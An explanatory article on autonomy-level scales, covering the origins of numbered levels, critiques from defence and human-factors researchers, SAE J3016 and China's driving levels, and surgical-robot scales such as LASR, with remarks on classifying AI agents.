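# Autonomy levels for AI agents: what the driving and surgery scales got wrong and how to classify agents better

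## What autonomy levels are and what people use them for

An autonomy level is a numbered or named class that indicates how much a system does without a person. The best-known levels are for cars. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, grades driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (full) in a document called J3016. Surgical robots and military drones have their own scales, and researchers have more recently proposed several for AI agents.

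An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as running code or buying goods, to reach a goal someone has set. By this definition, a program that compares flights to Lisbon, picks one and pays for it is an agent, but a chatbot that only lists the flights is not. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses a more formal checklist from Bommarito and colleagues. A system is minimally agentic if it has a goal and can perceive and act on its surroundings. To be fully agentic, it must also work in repeated cycles, adapt to feedback and have a condition for stopping.

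Automation, the older and simpler idea, means that a machine carries out a function a person used to carry out. People agree less about what autonomy means. As War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* points out, "autonomous robot" can suggest a vacuum cleaner to one listener and a film's killing machine to another, and published levels of autonomy rarely agree. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report from the committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, defines autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, within programmed limits, self-governing. This definition is useful because it applies to particular actions, so one machine can be autonomous in some things and not in others.

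An agent's capability is what it is able to do, and its permission is what it may do without asking. For example, an agent that is able to delete a database may still have to wait for approval before doing so. A handoff is a transfer of control between machine and person, in either direction, as when a driver switches on cruise control or an agent stops halfway through a job and returns it to its user.

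### From ten levels to four functions

Numbered levels go back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how operators control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Computers had begun to take over short stretches of this work. One system then under development at MIT let an operator store a routine for unscrewing a nut, start it with a button, and take the arm back by pulling the control stick or pressing stop. Neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes that arrangement well. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels gave engineers words for the ground in between, starting from a person who does the whole job up to the point of execution. Three of the higher levels run roughly as follows:

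- **Level 5:** the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- **Level 6:** the computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
- **Level 10:** the computer does the whole job if it decides the job should be done, and tells the person only if it decides the person should know.

The same computer could operate at level 5 or level 6. At level 5 it acts only if the operator approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator objects, so if the operator is away, the action goes ahead only at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ in whether the computer reports what it did always (level 7), on request (level 8), or when it decides to (level 9). So even the first scale combined authority and reporting in a single ranking.

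Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later divided what a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own level, so a system gets four levels instead of the single one it got on the 1978 scale.

Suppose an office uses two AI purchasing agents. One reads every supplier's catalogue and ranks the offers unaided, but a manager chooses the supplier and places the order. The other works from a price list that a clerk types in, then chooses and orders by itself. The first is high on gathering and analysis and low on deciding and acting, while the second is roughly the reverse. Rating both "medium" on a single scale would hide the fact that only the second can spend money.

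### Four uses, and why one scale rarely fits them all

Autonomy levels were first used for design, and Parasuraman and colleagues gave designers a procedure for choosing which functions to automate and how far. Designers judge each choice first by its effect on the performance of the people involved, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of wrong decisions. Human performance comes first because automation changes people's work as well as removing some of it, and can add new demands for coordination. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, explored intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved and aware of what was going on. A designer working this way has no reason to treat the highest level as the goal.

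People also use levels to tell users what they have bought. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) argues that the SAE levels do this badly because engineers wrote them for engineers. Its survey of 292 people compared SAE's terms with plainer ones written by the research team, which brought only mixed benefits. With both sets, people were best at telling the extremes apart, and the paper ends by proposing just two words, "driving" and "riding". Respondents were recruited through the websites of two university research centres on ageing and transport, so they may well have known more about car technology than the average buyer.

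Regulators also use autonomy levels. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, adopted SAE's levels as its standard categories. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) reported that many US states allowed cars without formal regulation only up to Level 2, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Agent levels are beginning to be used in a similar way, though so far only in voluntary guidance. Liu and colleagues convert a five-level agent scale into risk tiers, with stricter controls at each higher tier. The bottom two levels count as low risk, the middle two as medium and the top one as high.

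People also use the levels to assign blame for accidents. When Walter Huang, an engineer at Apple, died in March 2018 after his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California, Tesla said that he knew its Autopilot system was imperfect and that the crash could only have happened if he was not watching the road. Tesla could easily say this because Level 2, by definition, leaves supervision to the driver at all times. Canellas and Haga argue that nearly 70 years of research had shown that people are poor at this kind of monitoring, so the accident was foreseeable and the maker may share the liability. They are arguing for how courts should reason, and they cite no ruling that has adopted their argument.

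These four groups need different things. A designer wants details about each function. A person in the driver's seat mostly wants to know whether to keep watching. A regulator needs levels that an outsider can check and that reflect the likely harm. A court wants to know who could have prevented the harm.

According to SAE's text, its levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and the manufacturer's design intent determines them. That is good enough for two engineers comparing plans, but it gives a regulator nothing to test and a court evidence mainly of what the manufacturer intended.

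Seppelt and colleagues show that a scale that divides the driving between person and machine leaves out the work the division creates. The driver also has to watch the automation, respond to its messages and judge whether conditions suit it.

Autonomy level alone also doesn't determine an agent's risk tier. Liu and colleagues score agents on twelve other dimensions, and a top score on any one of them puts the agent in the high-risk tier. An agent whose user directs its every action is at the lowest autonomy level and would be rated low risk on that basis alone, but it counts as high risk if it handles regulated data or takes actions nobody can undo.

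### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

By 2012 the US Defense Department had funded many studies of levels of autonomy. A Defense Science Board task force reviewed them and advised the department to abandon levels. The task force found that most attempts to turn levels into plans relied on popularised versions of Sheridan's early work. Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing how an operator and a machine are interacting at a given moment in a mission. Planners turned it into a development roadmap and wrongly assumed that autonomy means handing a complete task to a computer, that a vehicle operates at a single level, and that the levels are separate steps of rising difficulty.

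The task force answered that a mission consists of many functions, which change as it goes on and often run at the same time, each with its own division of work between person and machine. A drone might hold its course without help while a person decides where to point the camera, and the division may change again for landing. Such a system is at several levels at once. The assumption about difficulty also fails for the 1978 scale. Moving from level 5 to level 6 may need almost no engineering, because somebody only has to change a request for approval into a notice.

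The task force blamed the roadmaps for "brittle" designs, which work as planned but fail when conditions change, leaving gaps that the services have to fill with extra staff. It thought the military used too little automation, so caution is unlikely to explain its complaint. It also wanted commanders to stop fearing machines that act without limits, because people supervise every system to some degree and a drone is no more fully autonomous than a soldier.

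The evidence that levels caused the brittle designs is weaker. The task force reviewed programmes but did not compare projects that used levels with projects that did not. Its most striking figure, as many as 170 people supporting a single drone patrol, concerns a different problem. The military had planned for 20 patrol orbits and came to demand 85. The point about several levels at once follows from how missions work, so it doesn't need such evidence. It applies equally to an agent that searches files freely but must ask before it sends an email.

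The task force proposed replacing levels with a description of who or what performs each mental function, at which rank of command and in which phase of the mission. Designers would also state what disadvantages that choice has elsewhere in the system.

### Do levels help designers?

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, debated levels of automation in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, then at North Carolina State University, wrote the lead paper. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he set out several existing criticisms, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes and that they address the wrong design question.

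Kaber still wanted to repair levels. He later summarized his position in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), where he called for descriptions of how people respond at each level, as the basis for more detailed design frameworks. He used SAE's levels as his example. His version of Level 3, where the car drives itself but may ask the person to take over, gave the person more to do than SAE's, including monitoring and navigation.

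Kaber's opponents thought the repair would fail. By their account, he argued that levels are handy and that human factors has nothing better to offer designers, so nobody should discard them before a replacement exists. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning said it was false that the field has nothing better to offer, and that this argument gets in the way of finding something better. They also doubted that levels predict much. The main evidence that levels do came from a 2014 pooled analysis of 18 studies, only four of which included participants who weren't students.

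Jamieson and Skraaning compared those four studies with their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full-scale simulator. For each study, they reported a rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance, which is 1 if performance rises with every step, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no trend. For routine performance of the main task, the five values were −0.816, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The studies disagree even on the direction of the effect, which suggests that the level of automation doesn't predict how well professionals perform.

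Five studies of quite different jobs cannot settle the question, and a study with a small sample can find no effect even when there is one. Defenders of the predictions made a similar complaint about a later study by the pair, and the two sides were still publishing replies to each other in 2024.

Jamieson and Skraaning also looked at practitioners' experience with levels. Several airlines had based their cockpit policies on a strict hierarchy of automation levels. With experience, they concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations. The airlines rewrote their policies so that pilots could choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody said yes. The airline case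 is much stronger evidence because it records organisations changing their policies after using them, whereas the workshop response came from a single audience.

Two creators of the four-function model also took part, and they disagreed. Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Sheridan was more pessimistic. EE World quotes him as doubting that anyone can make a science of dividing functions between people and machines, and as expecting the design of large systems to remain mostly "experience, art, and iterative trial and error." He added that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted by Canellas and Haga), and he named NHTSA's categories as an example of levels that do not suit their context.

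Much of this dispute is about whether levels predict how well people perform, and the sceptics have the stronger case, at least for skilled people doing complicated work. A programmer overseeing a coding agent fits that description better than a student in a laboratory does. Kaber's side is still right on the smaller point that designers need some shared words for who does what, and levels supply them. But a level that accurately describes how work is divided may not predict how well the person will do their share.

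### How the levels spread, and what to ask of them

People kept borrowing autonomy scales despite the criticism. SAE first published J3016 in 2014, and its levels, from 0 to 5, became the model for other scales. In 2017 a group of medical-robotics researchers proposed six similar levels for surgical robots, and several of the scales for AI agents also follow J3016. Liu and colleagues trace the lineage from the undersea scale through the four-function model and J3016 to the agent scale they adopt, which names its levels after the user's role, from operator to observer. The agent scales lack J3016's focus on a single task, driving, which the standard defines at length. An agent may do tasks as different as fixing software and booking a hotel.

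Anyone choosing or judging one of these scales can start by asking what the level measures, whether a person can take over, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. A level may measure what the system can do, what it is allowed to do, or only what its maker intended it to do, and the number doesn't show which. Level 6 of the 1978 scale works only if somebody sees the notice in time and understands enough to say no. According to Kaber, levels do not settle who is responsible, though Tesla's reply after Huang's death shows how easily a division of tasks can be mistaken for a division of blame.

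## How the driving levels are assigned and misread

An engineer classifies a driving feature under J3016 by answering a short series of questions about what the driver does and what the system does. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is 41 pages long, and much of it defines the words in those questions.

SAE's dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens there. It excludes choosing the destination, route and departure time, so a car doesn't gain a level by planning its own route. A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it for, such as road type, weather, speed and time of day. Fallback is what happens, and who acts, when the feature fails or leaves that domain. It may end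 with a person driving on or with the car in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as being parked on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights flashing.

### Five questions, six levels

With those terms in place, the procedure is short:

1. Does the feature steer or control speed on a sustained basis? If it does neither, it is Level 0.
2. Does it do both at once? If it does only one, it is Level 1.
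3. Does it also do all the watching and responding? If not, it is Level 2.
4. Does it perform the fallback itself whenever one is needed? If not, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work only within a limited operational design domain? If so, it is Level 4. If not, it is Level 5.

The word "sustained" excludes more features than it seems to. Automatic emergency braking acts for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged, so it does not raise a car above Level 0. Ordinary cruise control does not either, because it holds a set speed whatever the car in front does. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to that car, is Level 1.

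| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person on standby | Limited |
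| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The column on watching is slightly simplified. A Level 2 feature has to detect lane lines and other cars to steer, but it cannot recognise some events, and the driver has to handle those.

The biggest change for the person in the driver's seat comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 that person is still driving. At Level 3 they become what SAE calls a "fallback-ready user", who may stop watching the road but must respond to the system's request to take over. At Level 4 they are a passenger and may fall asleep.

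Level 5's "unlimited" driving conditions also have limits. A Level 5 system must be able to drive anywhere a typically skilled person reasonably could, so it may pull over in a whiteout or at a flooded road. SAE also allows a maker to claim Level 5 for a car that operates only inside the United States, if the restriction is legal or commercial rather than technical.

### One traffic-jam feature at three levels

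Suppose a carmaker builds a feature for slow, dense traffic on motorways. It steers, brakes and accelerates, so the answers to the first two questions are yes.

In the first version, the cameras recognise lanes and vehicles reliably but may miss a ladder lying in the road. Because the driver has to keep watching and brake for the ladder without a warning from the system, the feature is Level 2, even if ladders are rare.

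The engineers then improve the sensing until the feature can handle everything it is likely to meet in a jam. When the traffic clears, or the car reaches a crash scene where police are redirecting vehicles, the system issues a request to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person responds. The person no longer has to watch the road, and that change alone makes the feature Level 3. The definition assumes that someone who has looked away can take over in time, which is contested.

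Next, the engineers enable the car to pull over by itself. If it can do so only where there is an empty shoulder, the feature stays at Level 3. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee responsible for J3016, explained why in SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A failure might happen on a bridge without a shoulder, so the maker cannot guarantee that the car will always reach a minimal risk condition without help. Once the maker can guarantee this, except in rare catastrophes such as a total loss of power, the feature is Level 4, even though it still works only in motorway jams. A traffic-jam feature cannot reach Level 5, which requires the car to drive itself on ordinary roads in ordinary traffic too.

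A driver might notice no difference between the Level 3 and Level 4 versions for months, because they differ only in what happens at a rare event. Even then, the two cars may stop in the same way. If nobody answers a Level 3 car's request to take over, it may brake to a halt in its lane. SAE calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and does not count it as fallback. A Level 4 car may also stop in its lane, but that stop can count as reaching a minimal risk condition. The levels differ in whether the maker's design relied on a person to act first, which a witness could not tell from the stop.

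Remote help raises a similar problem. Wendling described a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked one, which it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. The vehicle is Level 3 if someone in an operations centre steers it past with a joystick, but Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the vehicle does the driving, though a passenger might not be able to tell the difference.

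### From two schemes of 2013 to the 2021 edition

SAE's task force largely adopted the levels that BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, had published in 2013 as part of a study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation. Also in 2013, NHTSA issued its own levels, from 0 to 4, which centred on the human operator's role in safety-critical control.

At BASt's highest level, the car still had limits, and it had to detect them and bring itself to a minimal risk condition. SAE kept this as Level 4, and its main change was to add a Level 5 without such limits, which in effect split NHTSA's top level in two. SAE also defined terms such as the dynamic driving task, and published the first edition of its levels in January 2014.

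SAE kept the six levels in later editions but tried to stop people misreading them. The 2016 revision clarified that each feature has a single level, while one vehicle may have several features at different levels. In 2018 SAE added that the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning they are categories without a ranking. By then the document was about three times its original length, and SAE had replaced the vague phrase "driving mode" with "operational design domain".

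For the 2021 edition, SAE worked with ISO, the international standards body, in a group that included nine countries by SAE International's count. The group clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4 and defined remote driving and remote assistance, which Wendling called one of the thorniest issues they faced. Earlier editions had allowed vehicles designed to run without a driver on board only at Levels 4 and 5, but such vehicles can now be Level 3 if a remote person stands ready to take over.

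The British standards catalogue lists the 2021 edition of ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* as current and under review. The German standards institute's entry for the standard shows that work on a successor began in August 2023.

### China's levels and its 2026 safety rules

China has its own classification, set out in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021), which took effect in March 2022. It also runs from 0 to 5 and broadly matches SAE's. Sina's *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (2026), a repost of a 2021 article, describes several differences.

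China calls Level 0 "emergency assistance" and uses it for systems that watch the road and warn the driver or briefly intervene. SAE treats such systems as outside its scheme, and its Level 0 means that the driver does all the driving. China calls Level 2 "combined driver assistance", while SAE calls it "Partial Driving Automation". The Chinese name gives a buyer less reason to think that the car drives itself.

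The Chinese standard and J3016 differ in substance at Level 3. If the person does not respond to a request to take over, the Chinese standard requires the system to reduce the risk, though Sina notes that it does not define the "appropriate" measures. Under J3016, a stop is optional. The article wrongly claims that SAE has no rule about giving control back. SAE expects features at Levels 1 to 3 to disengage immediately when the person asks, and allows a delay at Levels 4 and 5, for example in the middle of a tight curve.

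China kept this classification in 2026 and issued mandatory safety standards that use it. One covers combined driver assistance, meaning Level 2, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Li, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*, 2026). Another applies from 1 July 2027 to vehicles with Level 3 and Level 4 systems, except for automated parking (Xinhua, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026).

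According to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), the standard for Levels 3 and 4 requires a system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, and a Level 3 system must monitor whether the person is able to take over. The guide's compiler used language models to prepare it and warns that it is not authoritative, so anyone relying on these details should check the official text.

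In these standards, the level determines which vehicles the rules cover, and separate requirements deal with safety. This fits one of SAE's stated purposes for the levels, which is to answer "questions of scope" when governments write laws and standards.

### Features, rankings and "Level 2+"

SAE assigns levels to driving features, though people often speak of "a Level 3 car". One car may have Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. Its level at any moment is that of whichever feature is switched on, or Level 0 if none is. However, if a vehicle is built to run without a driver on every trip, the feature's level is in effect the vehicle's level too.

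The level number alone doesn't fully describe even a single feature. SAE's "usage specification" pairs the level with the operational design domain, as in "Level 4 at low speeds in designated urban centers". Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, because nothing unexpected gets onto the track. A Level 3 feature that handles bad weather and mixed traffic on open roads is much harder to build. SAE International acknowledges that the division of roles and the operating conditions are independent, and that it combined them into a single set of levels for simplicity.

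SAE also objects to the word "autonomous". It calls its scale one of driving automation, because even the most advanced systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands, and many depend on outside communication. SAE therefore never meant the scale to measure autonomy, though many autonomy scales have copied it.

The claim that the levels are nominal is harder to accept. Nominal classes have no order, like blood groups, whereas ordinal classes do, like shirt sizes. SAE is right that a higher level isn't necessarily better, more sophisticated or later to arrive, as the airport shuttle shows, but the levels are still ordered by how much of the driving the system takes over. From Level 0 to Level 4, each step gives the system more of the driving or the fallback, and the step to Level 5 removes the limits on where it can drive. SAE itself credits its task force with distinctions that give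 "a step-wise progression through the levels". It would be more accurate to call the scale ordinal in this respect, without treating it as a ranking of quality.

SAE rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 and qualified labels such as "partial" Level 4, since each level is meant to define exactly who does what. The standard does not mention "Level 2+", but Wendling did in SAE International's interview, saying, "There are no in-betweens!" Either the person has to keep watching or they don't, and a system that does all the driving except when it makes a mistake still needs a driver.

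Carmakers and commentators use "Level 2+", a label that breaks SAE's rules, mostly for features that steer and control speed and can also make turns, handle traffic lights or follow a route. *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, proposes making the label official. A feature that can turn at a junction or take a slip road would be Level 2+, while one that keeps to a single road would be Level 2, even if it changes lanes. Koopman wants regulators to treat Level 2+ like Level 3. He argues that drivers stop paying attention when a car does nearly everything well, so the car has to keep things safe until they re-engage.

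Koopman's evidence for the extra danger is indirect, drawn from fatal crashes involving plain Level 2 features and from research on attention. He noted in a 2022 post that US crash reports don't include miles driven, so nobody can calculate reliable crash rates from public data. But his proposal does identify a real gap, because a lane-keeping aid and a system that drives across a city can both be Level 2, even though they make very different demands on the person supervising them.

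SAE would state the operational design domain alongside the level. That keeps the roles clear, but it helps only if people quote both. "Level 2+" indicates that the feature does more, but a buyer may take it to mean that the driver can do less. China's driver-assistance standard draws a similar distinction without a new number. It deals separately with single-lane, multilane and navigation-assisted systems, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

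The last limit is that J3016 is not a safety standard. It imposes no requirements, and SAE warns against concluding that a feature is "unsafe" because it fails to meet the definition of a level. Meeting a definition doesn't make a feature safe either. SAE expects Level 3 and 4 features to refuse to operate outside their design conditions but does not expect the same of Level 2, so a motorway assistant that a driver can switch on in a busy town centre still meets the Level 2 definition. Koopman cites this as one reason governments should not write the levels into safety regulations. China's rules suggest a narrower conclusion, that a regulator can use the levels to specify which vehicles a rule covers as long as the rule adds its own safety requirements.

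### Is a prototype with a safety driver Level 4?

Companies that develop driverless cars usually test them on public roads with a trained person in the driver's seat. Under J3016 such a car may still be called Level 4, because the level depends on what the maker intends the finished feature to do. SAE applies this rule to test vehicles as well as to cars on sale, and it specifically rejects classifying a Level 4 design as Level 2 on the grounds that a test driver has to supervise it.

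Before the 2021 edition, two social researchers who spent three years interviewing developers of self-driving vehicles argued that a car that needs a backup driver to operate safely is in practice no higher than Level 3, whatever its maker hopes to achieve. They also worried that a label based on future performance distracts from the hazards of testing, such as a safety driver who grows complacent or is confused about what the car is doing.

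Their view misreads the current SAE text, which addresses the case directly. But it describes what is happening on the road more accurately than the official label does, and may even put the level too high. A Level 3 user can look away until the system issues a request, while a safety driver who must watch constantly and step in without warning is doing the job of a Level 2 driver.

The two answers address different questions. An investor may want to know what the company is trying to build, while it is more useful for a cyclist sharing the road with the prototype to know who is watching for cyclists today. The label "Level 4 design, under constant supervision" would give both of them the information they need, and a city that licenses road tests could require it.

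SAE defends relying on intent by arguing that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level and that one failure should not change the classification. A Level 5 feature does not drop to Level 4 because it encounters one road it can't handle, and a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user. This keeps the labels stable, but outsiders have no way to test them.

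Wendling thought the market would keep makers honest. A company that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would face serious liability, she said, and competitors would probably call it out. Those threats discourage makers from overstating a feature's level, but they do little to stop a maker from calling an ambitious feature Level 2 so that the driver remains responsible and stricter rules don't apply. In 2022 Koopman expected companies to use Level 2 labels to evade regulation.

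### Four weaknesses, and how far SAE's reply answers them

The researchers' objection to the prototype label was part of a broader critique, which identified four weaknesses in the levels.

Numbering the levels encourages people to believe that automation increases in a straight line, replaces human work piece by piece and improves with every level. People in the industry were surprised that Level 3 might be harder to engineer than Level 4, because Level 3 depends on a person being ready to take over. Many also treated Level 5 as the obvious goal, although John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, said in 2018 that he wasn't sure anyone would ever achieve it.

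The researchers also thought that the levels leave too little room for cooperation between people and machines. The scheme assigns parts of a known task to either the person or the machine. It has no obvious place for arrangements where the two continually adjust to each other, or where the task itself changes.

Their most concrete objection is that whether a driverless vehicle works depends on the road, the infrastructure and other people's behaviour, which the levels leave to an operational design domain that they do not specify. Simple technology has been enough to run London's Victoria line automatically since 1968 because the railway is closed to everything else. The same level can cover a shuttle on its own track at Heathrow and a minivan on public roads in Arizona, which have little else in common.

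Finally, they argued that these features of the scheme lead people to misuse it, by giving a whole vehicle a level that applies to only part of its operation or to something it might do in future. They wanted descriptions that start from the conditions in which a vehicle can operate.

Wendling responded to this kind of criticism in SAE International's interview, without naming these critics. She said J3016 is a convention that could have been different, but that it is comprehensive and coherent, and that people could not have the argument without its vocabulary. She described it as an engineering standard that is "not really aimed at the general public", and said that marketing people play games with names but technical people know the difference.

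This is a good defence against some of the misuse. A company that advertises "Level 2+", or rates a whole car by its best feature, is contradicting the text, and no definition can stop people from ignoring it. Wendling also has a point about vocabulary, because the complaint that a prototype is "really" Level 3 relies on SAE's own distinction between watching the road and performing the fallback.

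The claim about the intended audience is much weaker. One of SAE International's guiding principles is that the document should be useful in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse". SAE also publishes a simplified chart for lay readers, and Wendling expected the levels to appear as an icon on the window stickers of new cars. She admitted that the committee had found no correct way to draw the work of watching and responding. That work separates Level 2 from Level 3, and it is the part a driver most needs to understand. If the committee could not draw it, marketing is not the only cause of the public's confusion.

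The reply also fails for the label based on future performance. SAE's definitions require a company to describe a supervised prototype as Level 4 if that is the level it is being designed to reach. Critics called this a misuse, but SAE would have to change the text to prevent it. The reply partly works for the ladder. SAE explicitly denies that higher means better and says the categories have no ranking, but it numbered them consecutively, which suggests a ranking more than names or letters would have.

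Wendling's defence does little to answer the complaints about cooperation and surroundings, because they concern what the scheme omits rather than how people misuse it. SAE could fairly answer that a classification of driving roles does not have to describe a transport system, and that SAE already asks for the operating conditions to be stated with the level. But advertisements, news reports and state laws end up using the level alone, because it is a single digit and the conditions take a paragraph to describe.

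## How surgical robots are graded

In the two-page editorial *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) adapted the driving levels to medical robots. They called their six levels "one possible framework", meant to start a discussion. Writers on surgical autonomy have used versions of them since, and the American College of Surgeons was still explaining them to surgeons in June 2026.

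Most of the examples in this table come from the editorial, but the da Vinci and the Mako come from *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, 2021), a review organized by the same levels.

| Level | Name | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements, sometimes scaling them down | The da Vinci, whose instruments copy the hands of a surgeon at a console |
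| 1 | Robot assistance | Guides or restrains the tool while the surgeon keeps continuous control | The Mako, used in joint replacement |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Performs a task that the surgeon starts | STAR, an experimental robot that stitches where the surgeon indicates |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Works out a strategy for a person to choose or approve | A powered artificial leg that senses when the wearer wants to move |
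| 4 | High autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | None; the editorial imagines a "robotic resident" |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Performs a whole operation with nobody needed | None; "science fiction" in 2017 |

The clearest boundary is between Levels 1 and 2, where the surgeon's control changes from continuous to discrete. A surgeon using the Mako guides the tool throughout, while a surgeon using STAR indicates where the stitches should go, then watches and steps in if needed. Level 3 is less clear because, by definition, a person chooses or approves the strategy, but the artificial leg adjusts itself without the wearer's attention or approval.

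### Who generates, selects, executes and monitors

Two months later the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical devices, published a more detailed method. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), better known as IEC/TR 60601-4-1, divides a task into four functions that a person or machine must perform: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring what is happening. The method resembles the four-function model of Parasuraman and colleagues, but it splits deciding into proposing and choosing.

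When a robot shapes a thigh bone for an implant, generating means proposing where to cut, selecting means choosing one of the proposals, executing means cutting, and monitoring includes checking that the bone has not shifted. If a surgeon draws the plan and the robot cuts to it, the robot executes and shares in the monitoring. If the robot's software also proposes the plan, the robot generates as well, though the surgeon may still select.

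Even a yes or no for each function gives sixteen combinations, so a six-level scale has to leave some out or merge them. In *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, Nagy and Haidegger (2022) describe the six levels as a simplification of IEC's approach.

IEC guidance, which sets no requirements, offers manufacturers descriptive, binary and weighted methods for classifying a device's autonomy. It works through six examples, including an exoskeleton, a bone-shaping robot and an automatic defibrillator. It includes the defibrillator because the committee found that plenty of ordinary medical equipment has some autonomy without being a robot. The guidance is mainly meant to help manufacturers analyse risk, so classification is only a first step towards asking what could go wrong and whether the operator would notice.

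### The LASR scale and 49 cleared robots

The Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR) scale combines the six levels with IEC's four functions. Lee, Baker and colleagues built it from earlier versions and surgeons' comments in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024). They fault IEC for considering only technical measures and neglecting how people and robots interact. This is a little unfair, because IEC's guidance has sections on the operator's awareness, reaction time and ability to detect faults. But IEC's method does not give a surgeon a short answer.

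| LASR level | Generates | Selects | Executes | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no robot) | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| 1 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot's help | Surgeon, with the robot's help |
| 2 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| 3 | Robot | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| 4 | Robot | Robot, then the surgeon approves | Robot | Robot |
| 5 | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |

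The surgeon may supervise at any level. Leaving aside help and approval, the six levels cover only four of the sixteen combinations. For example, no row in the table matches a system that generates several plans from a patient's scans and leaves everything else to the surgeon, including choosing a plan and doing all the cutting. The purchasing agent that ranks suppliers but cannot place an order is a similar case.

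Lee and colleagues applied the scale to robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may be sold in the United States. They searched its databases for clearances from 2015 to 2023, and one researcher screened 37,981 records by hand. After grouping different versions of the same product, they had 49 robots:

- **Level 1:** 42 robots (86%)
- **Level 2:** 4 robots (8%)
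- **Level 3:** 3 robots (6%)
- **Levels 4 and 5:** none

The Level 3 robots were the TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants; the iSR'obot Mona Lisa, which positions needles for prostate biopsies; and the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, it says, every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. By this count, seven of the 49 robots do not fit that description.

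These percentages count each product once, however many operations it performs. Hospitals had installed almost 7,000 da Vinci systems by 2022, according to Nagy and Haidegger, but the review counts them all as one robot. The ratings also rest partly on manufacturers' websites, which are not a safe guide to what a device does. Three products were marketed with AI features that did not appear in the FDA's summaries.

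### Why one machine gets several levels

The scales disagree even about the simplest case, the da Vinci. Yang and colleagues put tele-operated robots like it at Level 0, because they do only what the surgeon wants. LASR reserves Level 0 for operations without a robot, so it puts the same machine at Level 1. Both conventions are still in use. In 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* described most commercial systems as Level 0, while *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* placed clinical use overwhelmingly at Level 1. A reader who compared the two might wrongly conclude that the field had advanced a level.

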